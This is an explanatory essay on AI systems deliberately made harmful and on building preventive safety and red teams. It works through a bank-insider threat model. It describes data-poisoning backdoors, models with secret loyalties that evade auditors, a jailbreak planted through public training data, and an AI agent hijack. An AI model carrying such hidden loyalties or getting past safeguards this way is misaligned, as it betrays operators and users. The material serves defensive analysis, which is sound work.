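# Preparing for AI systems designed to do harm: preventive safety teams and red-team exercises

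## What it means for an AI system to be harmful by design

An AI system is harmful by design when someone deliberately made it to cause harm. That person may have built it that way from the start, tampered with a project that other people meant to be safe, or altered a finished system. Most AI safety research deals instead with systems that do damage even though their makers wanted them to behave well. Deliberate harm calls for different preparation because the person behind it has a plan and can react to the defences.

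Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI assistant. If the assistant recommends bad loans because its developers used faulty data, it is harmful by mistake. If a swindler uses it to draft fraudulent letters, the harm comes from misuse of a sound system. But if an employee has secretly changed the assistant so that it steers elderly customers toward his own accounts, it is harmful by design, and it will do damage even when every customer uses it honestly.

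Such a change can stay hidden because developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. During training, a program gives the model many examples, scores its output, and each time slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights. A large model has billions of weights, which determine how it behaves, and nobody can read the model's aims from them the way a programmer reads source code. The weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who gets the files can run the model elsewhere or train it further into something its developer never intended.

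The usual classifications of AI risk have no obvious place for the bank employee who sabotages an AI assistant. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report sorts risks into malicious use (someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm), malfunctions (a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters) and systemic risks to society. A sabotaged assistant is malfunctioning from the bank's point of view, but it is working as the saboteur intended. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) offers a closer fit. It borrows a distinction between "malicious use" of AI for harmful ends and "malicious abuse", the exploitation of the AI system itself.

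### Yampolskiy's table of pathways

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous by when it acquires its dangerous properties and what causes them. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believed this was the first systematic attempt at such a classification. A system can acquire these properties before or after deployment. The cause can be someone's deliberate act, an error, something in the system's surroundings, or a change the system makes to itself. The two stages and four causes give eight categories, listed below with his examples.

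| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A saboteur alters the code, or a criminal writes a malicious system from scratch | A hacker takes over a working system and changes its objective |
| By mistake | Bugs, or goals that do not match human values | The system misinterprets an ambiguous command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
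| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own as it grows | A system behaves well for years, passes every test, and then turns on people |

Some cells are more serious proposals than others. Yampolskiy called the flipped bit highly unlikely and conceded that the line between the two stages is very blurry for a self-improving system. He also acknowledged that problems can enter at both stages of the same project.

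Yampolskiy thought the "on purpose, before deployment" category consisted mainly of military robots and cyber weapons, since armed forces paid for much AI research. He also included criminals who want software to commit crimes while shielding them from legal responsibility. The category also covers people who interfere with somebody else's work. These could be insiders with the necessary access ("a programmer, tester, even janitor", in his words), outsiders who break into an unfinished project and change or steal its code, or anyone who deliberately supplies unsafe training data. A weapons laboratory and a disgruntled tester both act deliberately and before deployment, but they have little else in common, and an organisation would defend itself against them in entirely different ways.

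Someone can corrupt an AI system after deployment, even if it was sound when its developers released it. One way is to change its fitness function, the numerical score that the system tries to maximise. For example, a system that searches for cancer treatments might be scored on minus the number of cancer cases, so that fewer cases mean a higher score. If an attacker removes the minus sign, the same system will use the same medical knowledge and planning skill to maximise the number of cases. The attacker contributes almost nothing, because the system already has the competence it needs. Present-day models use the score during training, so the comparable change to a finished model would be to its weights, but the attacker would still be exploiting abilities the model already had.

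The same cell also covers people who give a working system harmful orders or false information. Yampolskiy expected off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" architecture to make this easy, and that phrase describes the general-purpose models companies now sell fairly well. These people misuse a system that was not designed to do harm, so the cell is broader than harm by design.

People may also disagree about what counts as "harmful". Yampolskiy pointed out that one society's correctly working system may look malevolent to another, and that somebody will have to decide what counts as malevolent AI and what is only a more effective weapon. An organisation that wants to protect its own project can mostly avoid this dispute by asking whether someone has secretly given the system a purpose other than the declared one.

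### Whether deliberate design is the worst case

Yampolskiy's main thesis was that malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety. He argued that someone who sets out to build a dangerous system can include every unsafe component that might otherwise arise by accident, and can add more, so deliberately malevolent AI is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. Sceptics commonly object that the feared side effects depend on how engineers build future systems and may never appear. Yampolskiy thought that malevolent design answers this objection, because a designer who wants to cause harm will make sure that it happens.

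The claim about severity is sound, but it compares only worst cases. If a malicious designer can reproduce any accidental fault, then the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accidental one at the same level of capability. A doomsday cult with a few rented computers may be able to include every fault in the literature and still produce a weak system, while a well-funded laboratory with good intentions could make a mistake in a far more powerful one. The claim about defence seems stronger to me because a saboteur, unlike a bug, can choose the least inspected part of a project and change plans when engineers start looking.

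Neither claim shows that anyone is likely to design an AI system to do harm. The effort a threat deserves depends on its probability as well as the damage it could do, and the argument includes no estimate of that probability.

Yampolskiy made only one comparison of likelihood, with the science-fiction story in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels. He considered that the least likely path of all.

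Later work has not filled the gap. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, expanded Yampolskiy's table into a larger classification and applied it to 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35% of the risks, and the intent was unclear in the rest. Only 13% of the risks arose before deployment, while 62% arose after it. These figures reflect what people have written about, not how often harm occurs, and Slattery and colleagues state that their database does not capture likelihood or severity. They also note that risks humans cause before deployment have received minimal attention, which is a reason to study sabotage during development but does not show that it is common.

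### Who might do it, and what would help them

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organizations that might want a malevolent AI system: militaries, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly, villains who want to take over the world, black-hat hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people who want an AI to kill them, psychopaths who want a place in history, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical AI safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding.

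The list is odd, and they said it was far from comprehensive. The deniers hardly belong on it, since someone who ignores caution to prove a point causes harm by mistake. The list also does not show which of these people have the skill or access to succeed. That is covered by a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack, with what access, by what steps and to what end. The list is useful because it includes respectable institutions and the safety researchers themselves, and an organisation that looks only for hackers and cultists will miss threats from its own staff.

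Pistono and Yampolskiy identified two conditions that favour such projects. The first is the absence of an oversight board, a group of AI experts who would judge whether each research proposal might lead to general AI, a system able to solve problems in any domain. They thought such a board could limit or slow dangerous research but was very unlikely to stop it entirely. The second is secrecy. They argued that closed source code lets a group work where outsiders can't see what it is doing, and cited Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

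They supported both conditions with reasoning and analogies, not data, and the case against secrecy is the weaker of the two. They admitted that open code could let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one, and that they did not know how to prevent this. The worry is greater with present-day models, because published weights give anyone the trained model's capabilities. An organisation can reasonably keep its weights confidential from the world, but secrecy helps a saboteur when it lets one person change the project without colleagues being able to see the change.

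Pistono and Yampolskiy defended publishing on the subject by arguing that computer security researchers study and publish attacks as well as defences, and that this helps defenders. They added a rule about withholding details that would help an attacker. In The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy compared himself to a medical researcher who studies how diseases spread in order to fight them. According to Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do*, the paper's worst outcomes were no worse than what humans had already done or threatened to do to themselves. This is a fair comment on the novelty of the outcomes, but it offers little reassurance, because they include nuclear war and engineered disease.

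Computer security also has an organised way to study attacks before a real one happens. The *red team* entry in a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. Without that authorisation, the red team's work would be an intrusion. The exercise shows what a successful attack would do and which defences work. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the blue team as the group that defends against these mock attackers, over a significant period and in realistic working conditions.

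### How much security is enough

Methods borrowed from computer security may have to meet a stricter standard in AI safety. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that the two fields have different goals. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks. When an attack succeeds, someone loses money or privacy, but the defenders get another chance. They thought failures of today's narrower AI systems were about as serious. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might leave no second chance after a single failure, so the goal there must be to prevent every attack from succeeding.

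They then conceded that nobody can reach this goal, because every security system eventually fails, and that the best available result is a system that is *probably* safe. Recent tests of AI models support this, though they concern misuse of deployed systems and not sabotage. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally promising, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure, but the arithmetic shows why safeguards that stop most attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker.

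"Zero successful attacks" is useless as a pass mark because every organisation fails it. It makes more sense as a warning against relying on any one barrier where a failure would be irreversible. The practical aim is to make attacks succeed less often and to notice the successful ones while there is still time to act.

### Three routes to a harmful system

Work on malicious design continued in the Netherlands, chiefly through Nadisha-Marie Aliman at Utrecht University and Leon Kester at the research organisation TNO. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) reduced the table to four cells, based on whether harm was deliberate or a mistake and whether it arose before or after deployment, and filled them with real events. Their examples of deliberate harm before deployment were mostly deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. In one case, a fraudster cloned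 a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000. Their examples of deliberate harm after deployment were mainly attacks by security researchers, who targeted working systems to disclose their weaknesses. Aliman and her colleagues suspected, however, that criminals might be exploiting other weaknesses unnoticed.

These cases show that people use AI for deliberate harm. They are much weaker evidence about models with hidden purposes, and a voice-cloning program is arguably an ordinary tool that people misuse. Aliman and colleagues acknowledged that some cases are hard to classify and that such a record misses cases nobody noticed or reported. A companion study, *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* (2020), examined deepfake disinformation in virtual-reality journalism and offered no hope of a single solution, only of defences that people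 improve step by step.

Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Immoral Programming*, drew finer distinctions: malicious actors could exploit a system already in use, poison its training data, sabotage it before deployment, or deliberately design a harmful one. An organisation deciding what to do can most usefully group these possibilities by who controls the project when the harm is introduced, which gives three routes.

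- **A hostile developer** builds its own system in order to cause harm. It chooses the data, writes the code and holds the weights, and nobody with authority over the project objects.
- **Tampering with a legitimate project** means secretly changing the data, code or weights of a system that others intend to be safe. The culprit may be an intruder or an insider, which means anyone whose job gives them legitimate access, senior leaders included.
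- **Alteration of a finished model** happens after training. Someone steals the weights, gains access to a running copy, or downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), and then changes how it behaves.

An organisation's own team can guard against tampering and alteration by controlling access to the training data, checking the code, protecting the weights, and testing the model before anyone relies on it. It can do hardly anything about a hostile developer, because it has no access to that developer's project and no power to stop it. Yampolskiy thought that very little could be done to prevent the creation of malevolent AI until it is recognised as a crime, and making it a crime is a task for legislators.

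Open-weight models also limit what a team can do about alteration. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and to trace. Before publishing the weights, a developer can test how easily others could alter its model to do harm, and it can decide not to publish them. It cannot recall copies after publication, and a hostile developer may use one to build a harmful system with much less work.

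## Working out who could build in harm, and how

An organisation can do little about a hostile developer elsewhere, so its threat model should start with its own project. The model should identify who could change the data, code or weights, and what that person would have to do. This description has to be specific enough for a colleague to disagree with it and a security manager to act on it, so "a hacker poisons the model" is too vague.

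The table below is an invented threat model for the bank employee who wants the AI assistant to steer elderly customers toward his own accounts. In this example, he prepares the records of customer conversations that the bank uses to train the assistant. The table divides the attack into steps and lists at least one way the bank could block or notice each step.

| Step | What he needs | Where the bank could block it | Where the bank could notice it |
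|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He decides to try | A motive, and a job with access to the training data | Give fewer people that access | Colleagues report odd behaviour |
| 2. He gets altered records into the training data | Permission to edit, and a reviewer who misses the change | Require a second person to approve each edit | A log of who changed what |
| 3. The assistant learns the behaviour | Enough altered records, and no later training that erases the effect | Retrain on records from a separate, verified source | Comparisons between checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) |
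| 4. The assistant passes its audit | Auditors who never test the relevant situation | Let an independent auditor stop the release | Trial conversations with fictional elderly customers |
| 5. He collects money before anyone stops him | Customers who follow the advice | Limit the transfers that the assistant can propose | Complaints, and unusual payments to a few accounts |

The bank probably already has most of what is in the fifth row, because banks watch for suspicious payments whether or not AI is involved. This is a good reason to trace the attack all the way to the harm. A team that stops at the trained model will look for unusual ways to inspect its weights and may overlook the payment checks that the fraud department already runs.

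The bank should also estimate how many customers could lose money, how much they could lose, and whether it could pay them back. A loss it can reverse within a week deserves less effort than one that customers discover years later.

### Which people to include

Pistono and Yampolskiy listed eleven kinds of potential culprit but did not describe their skill or access. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, provide some of this information for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers, because states have large budgets, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. The risk of diplomatic damage and retaliation restrains them. They rank insiders next, as moderately likely. Insiders already have access and know where the monitoring is weak, but they could go to prison.

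Banerjee and Aarne also think terrorist groups are moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed, because most could manage only crude attacks on public data. Their last category is AI systems that acquire their own goals and tamper with the training of their successors. Nobody intends the harm in that case, so it isn't harm by design, but many of the same controls would help.

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their main list, reasoning that ransomware and data theft pay better for less technical effort. This is plausible for a frontier model, where a criminal might bias the model's investment advice but would still need traders to follow it. Leaving criminals off the list would be a mistake for the bank, because its customers trust the assistant with their savings and its most likely attacker is an employee trying to steal money. Banerjee and Aarne wrote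 about threats to US national security and ranked the actors by judgement, without probabilities or counts of incidents, so an organisation can borrow their categories but has to do its own ranking.

How an attacker could build in harm depends largely on their access. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a large model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In the second, they use smaller and mostly private datasets to turn it into a useful assistant. An outsider can try to tamper with pretraining by putting documents on the web, but can't control whether the developer collects them or filters them out. Tampering with the second stage usually requires an insider, who can also see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this private data less carefully because they expect attacks from the internet rather than from their own staff.

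Threat models are most likely to omit the insiders who approve them. Senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for leaders who abused power without accountability. Those frauds did not involve AI models, so they are poor evidence of how likely an executive is to corrupt one, but they do show that seniority is no reason to exclude someone from a threat model. Junior engineers belong in it too, because they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention than a chief executive.

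### What researchers have demonstrated

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, has tested something close to Yampolskiy's example of the missing minus sign. According to *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022), its researchers ran the test after being invited to consider the security risks of their field for a conference hosted by Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company's program for proposing new molecules normally rewarded predicted activity against a disease and penalised predicted toxicity.

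Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues inverted the logic of a drug-discovery program as a test, which they describe in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The program produced 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

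The result was a list of 40,000 designs that software predicted to be toxic. To turn one into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance, confirm that the prediction was right, and find a way to use it. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough such agents. That is a good objection to counting each design as a new threat, because an attacker who can't manufacture a known poison gains little from a new one.

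But the objection doesn't affect the point about design. As in Yampolskiy's example, the program was already competent. In a threat model, giving such a program a harmful objective is therefore an easy step for anyone who controls it. The hard steps are getting control of it beforehand and doing the laboratory work afterwards, and defenders should concentrate on those.

Data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend, has been tested much more systematically. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied how many documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models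 train on more data, so under that assumption an attacker would soon need an impractical amount of text, and large models would be safer for that reason alone.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and each received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through its training data. The researchers tried to make each model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, a behaviour they could measure during pretraining.

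One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest's, yet the attack was about equally effective in both. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success, and every model that had received at least 250 poisoned documents finished training with an increase above 200.

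They found the same pattern in smaller experiments. One used a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. In another, they poisoned the later training of an existing assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that it would comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. This result is more relevant to the bank than the headline figure, because its employee would be interfering with this kind of later training.

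The study is strong evidence that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of the data, but weaker evidence that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and more complicated behaviour might require more examples. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size", but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

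### What people have seen outside the laboratory

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on AI integrity are already occurring, and they cite one case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used that text in training. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. If this account is right, one person with no inside access altered a widely used model. However, the account comes from a write-up that Pliny co-wrote, and he was exposing a weakness. The case suggests that such an attack is feasible, but it doesn't show that the attack hurt anyone.

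In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's information about where it came from. Without evidence that somebody arranged it, the behaviour counts as a malfunction. A deliberate version could have looked much the same from outside, so people building a threat model can't infer intent from observed behaviour alone.

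Criminal chatbots are the clearest examples of AI sold for harmful purposes. Since 2023, sellers have offered products under names like WormGPT and advertised them as free of the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop mainstream chatbots from helping with fraud. A seller can make one by training an open-weight model further until it no longer refuses, which alters a finished model to make it harmful by design. A seller can also relabel someone else's chatbot, add instructions meant to get around its refusals, and charge more for it, which is ordinary misuse.

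The advertisements are poor evidence of what these products can do, because the sellers have strong reasons to exaggerate and a cheated buyer can hardly complain to a regulator. Criminal chatbots do show that there is demand for AI without safeguards. But because the buyers know what they are paying for, these chatbots are not evidence of how often someone hides a harmful purpose inside a product that other people trust. Banerjee and Aarne can therefore rank criminals low as potential tamperers even though criminals are active buyers of these chatbots.

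### Secret loyalties

The gibberish backdoor served nobody's interests, but an attacker who corrupts a real model will usually want something from it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) studies models that advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to their operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the principal, who could be a state, a company executive or another powerful person.

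An attacker who builds a backdoor with a fixed trigger decides in advance what sets it off and what happens next. A secret loyalty can be much more flexible. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, Kwon and colleagues describe two ways in which it can vary. It can activate on anything from a single password to every conversation that offers an opportunity, and the model's freedom to choose what to do can range from one prescribed action to anything that would help the principal.

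An attacker might want a coding assistant to help a rival company. In a narrow version, the assistant inserts a specific flaw whenever it finds a certain word in a file. In the broadest version, it examines each task for a chance to help the rival and chooses the method itself, perhaps recommending the rival's product in one project and delaying a competing feature in another. The two versions can overlap, since a password can also activate a loyalty that lets the model choose its own actions.

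With a fixed trigger, the attacker needs a way to get the trigger to the model after release, which gives defenders another place to stop him. A broad loyalty removes that step, but the attacker has to train a more complicated disposition and accept that the model may act when somebody is watching.

Researchers have built only the simpler versions. Kwon and colleagues report that Lamerton and Roger trained open-weight Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under specific conditions, and that auditors who could examine only the models' behaviour could not reliably tell them from normal ones. Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build the broader kind with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but thought this could change soon.

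### How likely is a secret loyalty?

The concern about company leaders and states rests mainly on their opportunity to build in harm and what they could gain from it. Company leaders have access and can explain away unusual requests. States have money and patience, and can recruit an employee instead of breaking in. As companies and governments hand more work to AI, hidden influence over a widely used model becomes more valuable to both company leaders and states.

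Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A disloyal model that helps to train other models could pass on its disloyalty, so one successful attack might affect several generations of models. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note and expresses limited confidence in its conclusions. Still, the argument gives an organisation a reason to reconsider its threat model when it lets AI systems train their successors, even if no new attacker has appeared.

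Defenders may also have an easier job here than with a model that develops harmful aims by accident, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody. Auditors can list the people and institutions that might have arranged it, and compare how the model treats each one with how it treats similar ones. Kwon and colleagues call this a "tractable defensive foothold". Nobody can make a comparable list of every aim that might emerge by accident. The approach works less well for the bank, where the beneficiary might be a shell company that no auditor has heard of.

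Competition between developers also helps. One attacker is unlikely to reach every developer, so models from different companies probably won't share a loyalty, and a customer can use one to check another's work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers for this reason. The protection disappears if one company gets so far ahead that nobody else's model can check its model's work, or if all the models learned from the same poisoned data.

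The threat of punishment can deter a human attacker. If investigators find that an employee built a hidden loyalty into an AI system, the company can dismiss the employee and prosecutors can bring charges, whereas catching one accidental fault does not discourage the next. Deterrence is weaker against a foreign intelligence service, and weaker still against a chief executive who decides what the company investigates.

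These advantages make a secret loyalty easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, which is itself hard to defend against. They depend on people keeping logs, running the comparisons and following up. Neither side offers a probability, and the sources are not independent, since Banerjee is also a co-author of the paper by Kwon and colleagues. The closest example in a deployed frontier model is Grok 4's behavior, which its developer says was accidental. Narrow loyalties seem technically feasible now, but the likelihood of anyone installing one in a major product is unknown.

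### Judging likelihood in three stages

When a likelihood is unknown, people are tempted to choose whichever figure suits them. In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, propose a more orderly way to collect the evidence. They divide the assessment of whether people will use an AI system maliciously into three stages, whose initials give the framework its name.

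- **Plausibility:** can the system serve the malicious purpose at all, even once? Testers need not carry out the harmful act, because success at a closely related task may be enough.
- **Performance:** how well does it work? Researchers measure its quality, reliability and cost, and compare it with what an attacker could do by other means.
- **Observed use:** do people really do it? The evidence comes from monitoring, investigations and databases of incidents.

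Assessors first have to decide which malicious uses to examine. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts, looking at past incidents and using threat modelling, among other methods.

Each stage has a weakness. A plausibility test may find no dangerous ability only because the testers didn't try hard enough, since better instructions or additional tools can bring out abilities that nobody expected. Goldstein and Sastry therefore recommend a safety margin, which lets assessors treat a danger as plausible if a system comes close to doing something dangerous and modest further training might close the gap. At the observed use stage, a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because malicious people hide what they do.

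Goldstein and Sastry designed the framework to assess the misuse of general-purpose systems and excluded systems built for a narrow harmful task. The framework also works for tampering if the assessor examines the method of attack instead of the AI system. For example, an outsider might plant poisoned documents on the web to put a harmful backdoor into a commercial model.

The threat is plausible. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters using 250 documents, and the difference between those models and a commercial one is small enough to fall within a reasonable safety margin.

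How well the attack would work is much less certain. That study did not test whether the backdoor survives safety training, and an outsider can't ensure that a developer will use the poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter which catches 99.9% of poisoned text would force the outsider to plant a thousand times as much. As they point out, this is still a small fraction of a frontier model's training data, but planting 250,000 documents unnoticed is harder than planting 250. Someone who only wants harmful answers can instead download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, so poisoning makes sense mainly for an attacker who needs to influence a model that *other* people will use.

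Pliny's account of DeepSeek R1 describes an observed use, which involved a researcher and no reported injury. The evidence as a whole justifies checking where training data comes from, which takes fairly few resources, and testing whether planted behaviour survives the developer's own safety training. It does not justify assuming that every large model already contains a backdoor.

The same exercise gives a different result for the inverted drug-discovery program. Urbina and colleagues established that designing toxic molecules this way is plausible. They did not show that the designs would help an attacker more than well-known poisons would, which is the performance question von Csefalvay raises.

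### Multiplying the steps

The bank can now return to its employee and try to estimate his chance of success. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the bank gives him a 0.3 chance of deciding to try, 0.4 of getting the altered records past a reviewer, 0.5 of producing the behaviour he wants, 0.5 of passing the audit and 0.8 of collecting money before anyone stops him. The chance that he completes all five steps is

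0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.024,

or about one in forty. Now the bank adds a second reviewer, who cuts the chance at the second step from 0.4 to 0.1. The result falls to 0.006, a quarter of what it was. That ratio is more trustworthy than either figure, because it stays the same however badly the bank has guessed the other four numbers, as long as the new reviewer does not affect them.

The multiplication is valid only if each number is the chance of that step *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. People often estimate the steps as if they were independent, but an employee who can get past the reviewers may be able to get past the auditors for the same reason. If he also controls the audit, his chance at the fourth step is 1 instead of 0.5. The total is then 0.012, twice what an analyst who kept the old figure would report.

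The problem gets worse if the attacker is more senior. A manager who appoints the second reviewer as well as the auditor can choose people who won't look closely. The second step goes back to 0.4 and the fourth is 1, which gives 0.048, twice the risk the bank had before it added any protection. If the bank thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the attacker is this manager and not the ordinary employee, its overall estimate is

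0.75 × 0.006 + 0.25 × 0.048 = 0.0165.

Almost three-quarters of that risk comes from the less likely attacker. The bank should therefore estimate the chain's probability separately for each kind of person before combining the results. It should do the same for each route, because an attacker who can't alter the training records may try to replace the finished weights. Dividing an attack into more steps can also make it look less likely than it is, because each added probability below 1 lowers the product.

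Even with invented numbers, the calculation can help the bank choose between protections. Suppose the bank adds another reviewer whom the manager also appoints. Even if that reviewer catches every change by the ordinary employee, the overall risk is still 0.012. If the bank instead moves the audit out of the manager's control, his chance of passing drops back to 0.5 and the overall risk falls to 0.0105.

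## Setting up a preventive safety team early

The bank can most easily take the audit out of the manager's control before the project starts, when nobody has a model to defend or a release date to meet. A preventive safety team makes changes like this. It is a standing group that works to foresee and block deliberate harm, and an organisation forms it before training a system.

The table below follows the bank's assistant from design to release. For each stage, it lists what a team starting then can still prevent and what it can only detect.

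| Stage | What the team can still prevent | What it can only detect |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One person controlling the data, the training and the audit | A backdoor in a model that the bank downloads as its starting point |
| Data collection | Altered records entering the training set | Altered records in data that the bank already holds |
| Training | Unapproved changes to the code and checkpoints | Behaviour that the model has already learned from altered records |
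| Testing | The release of a corrupted model | Anything that someone built in earlier |
| Release | Replacement of the approved weights | Losses among customers who have already followed bad advice |

The biggest change comes when training begins. Until then, the bank can remove an altered record by deleting it. Once the model has trained on the record, deleting it doesn't change the weights, so the bank has to either retrain the model or search it for an effect the bank can't describe in advance.

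Late checks of the data also catch less than people might expect. Suppose an employee has hidden 250 altered records among a million, and a new team reads 1,000 records at random just before training. The sample has about a 22% chance of including at least one altered record, and the reader would still have to recognise it. A team that had started before data collection could have made sure a second person approved every edit.

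A team that starts during testing can still hold back the release, but it may find that nobody kept logs. For the bank, "early" therefore means before the bank collects any data, and preferably while colleagues are still deciding who will control what. If the bank plans to build on someone else's open-weight model, part of the training is already over, so the team should have a say in which model to use.

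### Teams that already exist

Computer security got its best-known standing team only after a disaster. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Administrators at different sites worked on fixes separately, and some had disconnected from the network they needed for sharing those fixes. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and pass on fixes. The team gave the internet a permanent point of contact, but it couldn't order anyone to install a fix.

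AI companies began forming specialist teams about thirty years later. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had set up its AI red team in 2018, and Google publicly introduced its own in 2023. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes how Google's team imitates attackers ranging from foreign states to malicious insiders, with simulated attacks that include poisoning data and planting backdoors in models. The team works alongside Google's older red team for conventional security and sends written accounts of its attacks to the teams concerned.

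Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has mostly tested how dangerous AI models could be. Part of Logan Graham's job as head of the team was to judge when a model was too dangerous to release. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how, in 2024, the team launched a thousand copies of a model with instructions to hack simulated targets. Tests like this one show what a model could do for a criminal, but they would not necessarily reveal that an employee had tampered with it.

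Anthropic's 2025 security plans were more relevant to the threat of tampering. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported that the company planned an in-house security team, an executive risk council, several clearance levels for employees, and training on insider risk.

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to keep very capable future systems under human control. The team was mainly concerned with models developing harmful aims by accident, but some of its methods could also help against aims that someone planted deliberately.

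Google's team comes closest to a preventive safety team because it imitates people who want to corrupt a model. But Fabian and Rosenblatt do not say whom it reports to or whether it can stop a project, and an outsider would need to know both to judge its independence.

### Mandate, skills and size

The bank should first decide what the team is for. A broad mandate covering every AI fault gives employees one place to report anything odd, but ordinary bugs arrive every day with deadlines, so the team keeps postponing its work on sabotage. A mandate limited to deliberate harm protects that work, but the team may turn away a case that looks like an accident. A sensible compromise is to keep the narrow mandate but let the team investigate any unexplained behaviour until it has ruled out intent.

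The team needs conventional security skills as well as knowledge of AI. Fabian and Rosenblatt argue that real attackers take the easiest route, and note that Google's AI specialists sometimes need the conventional red team to get them into an internal system first.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack that a team with only one kind of expertise could easily have missed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time.

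A fraud investigator may be as valuable to the bank as another machine-learning engineer, because the employee in its threat model eventually has to collect money.

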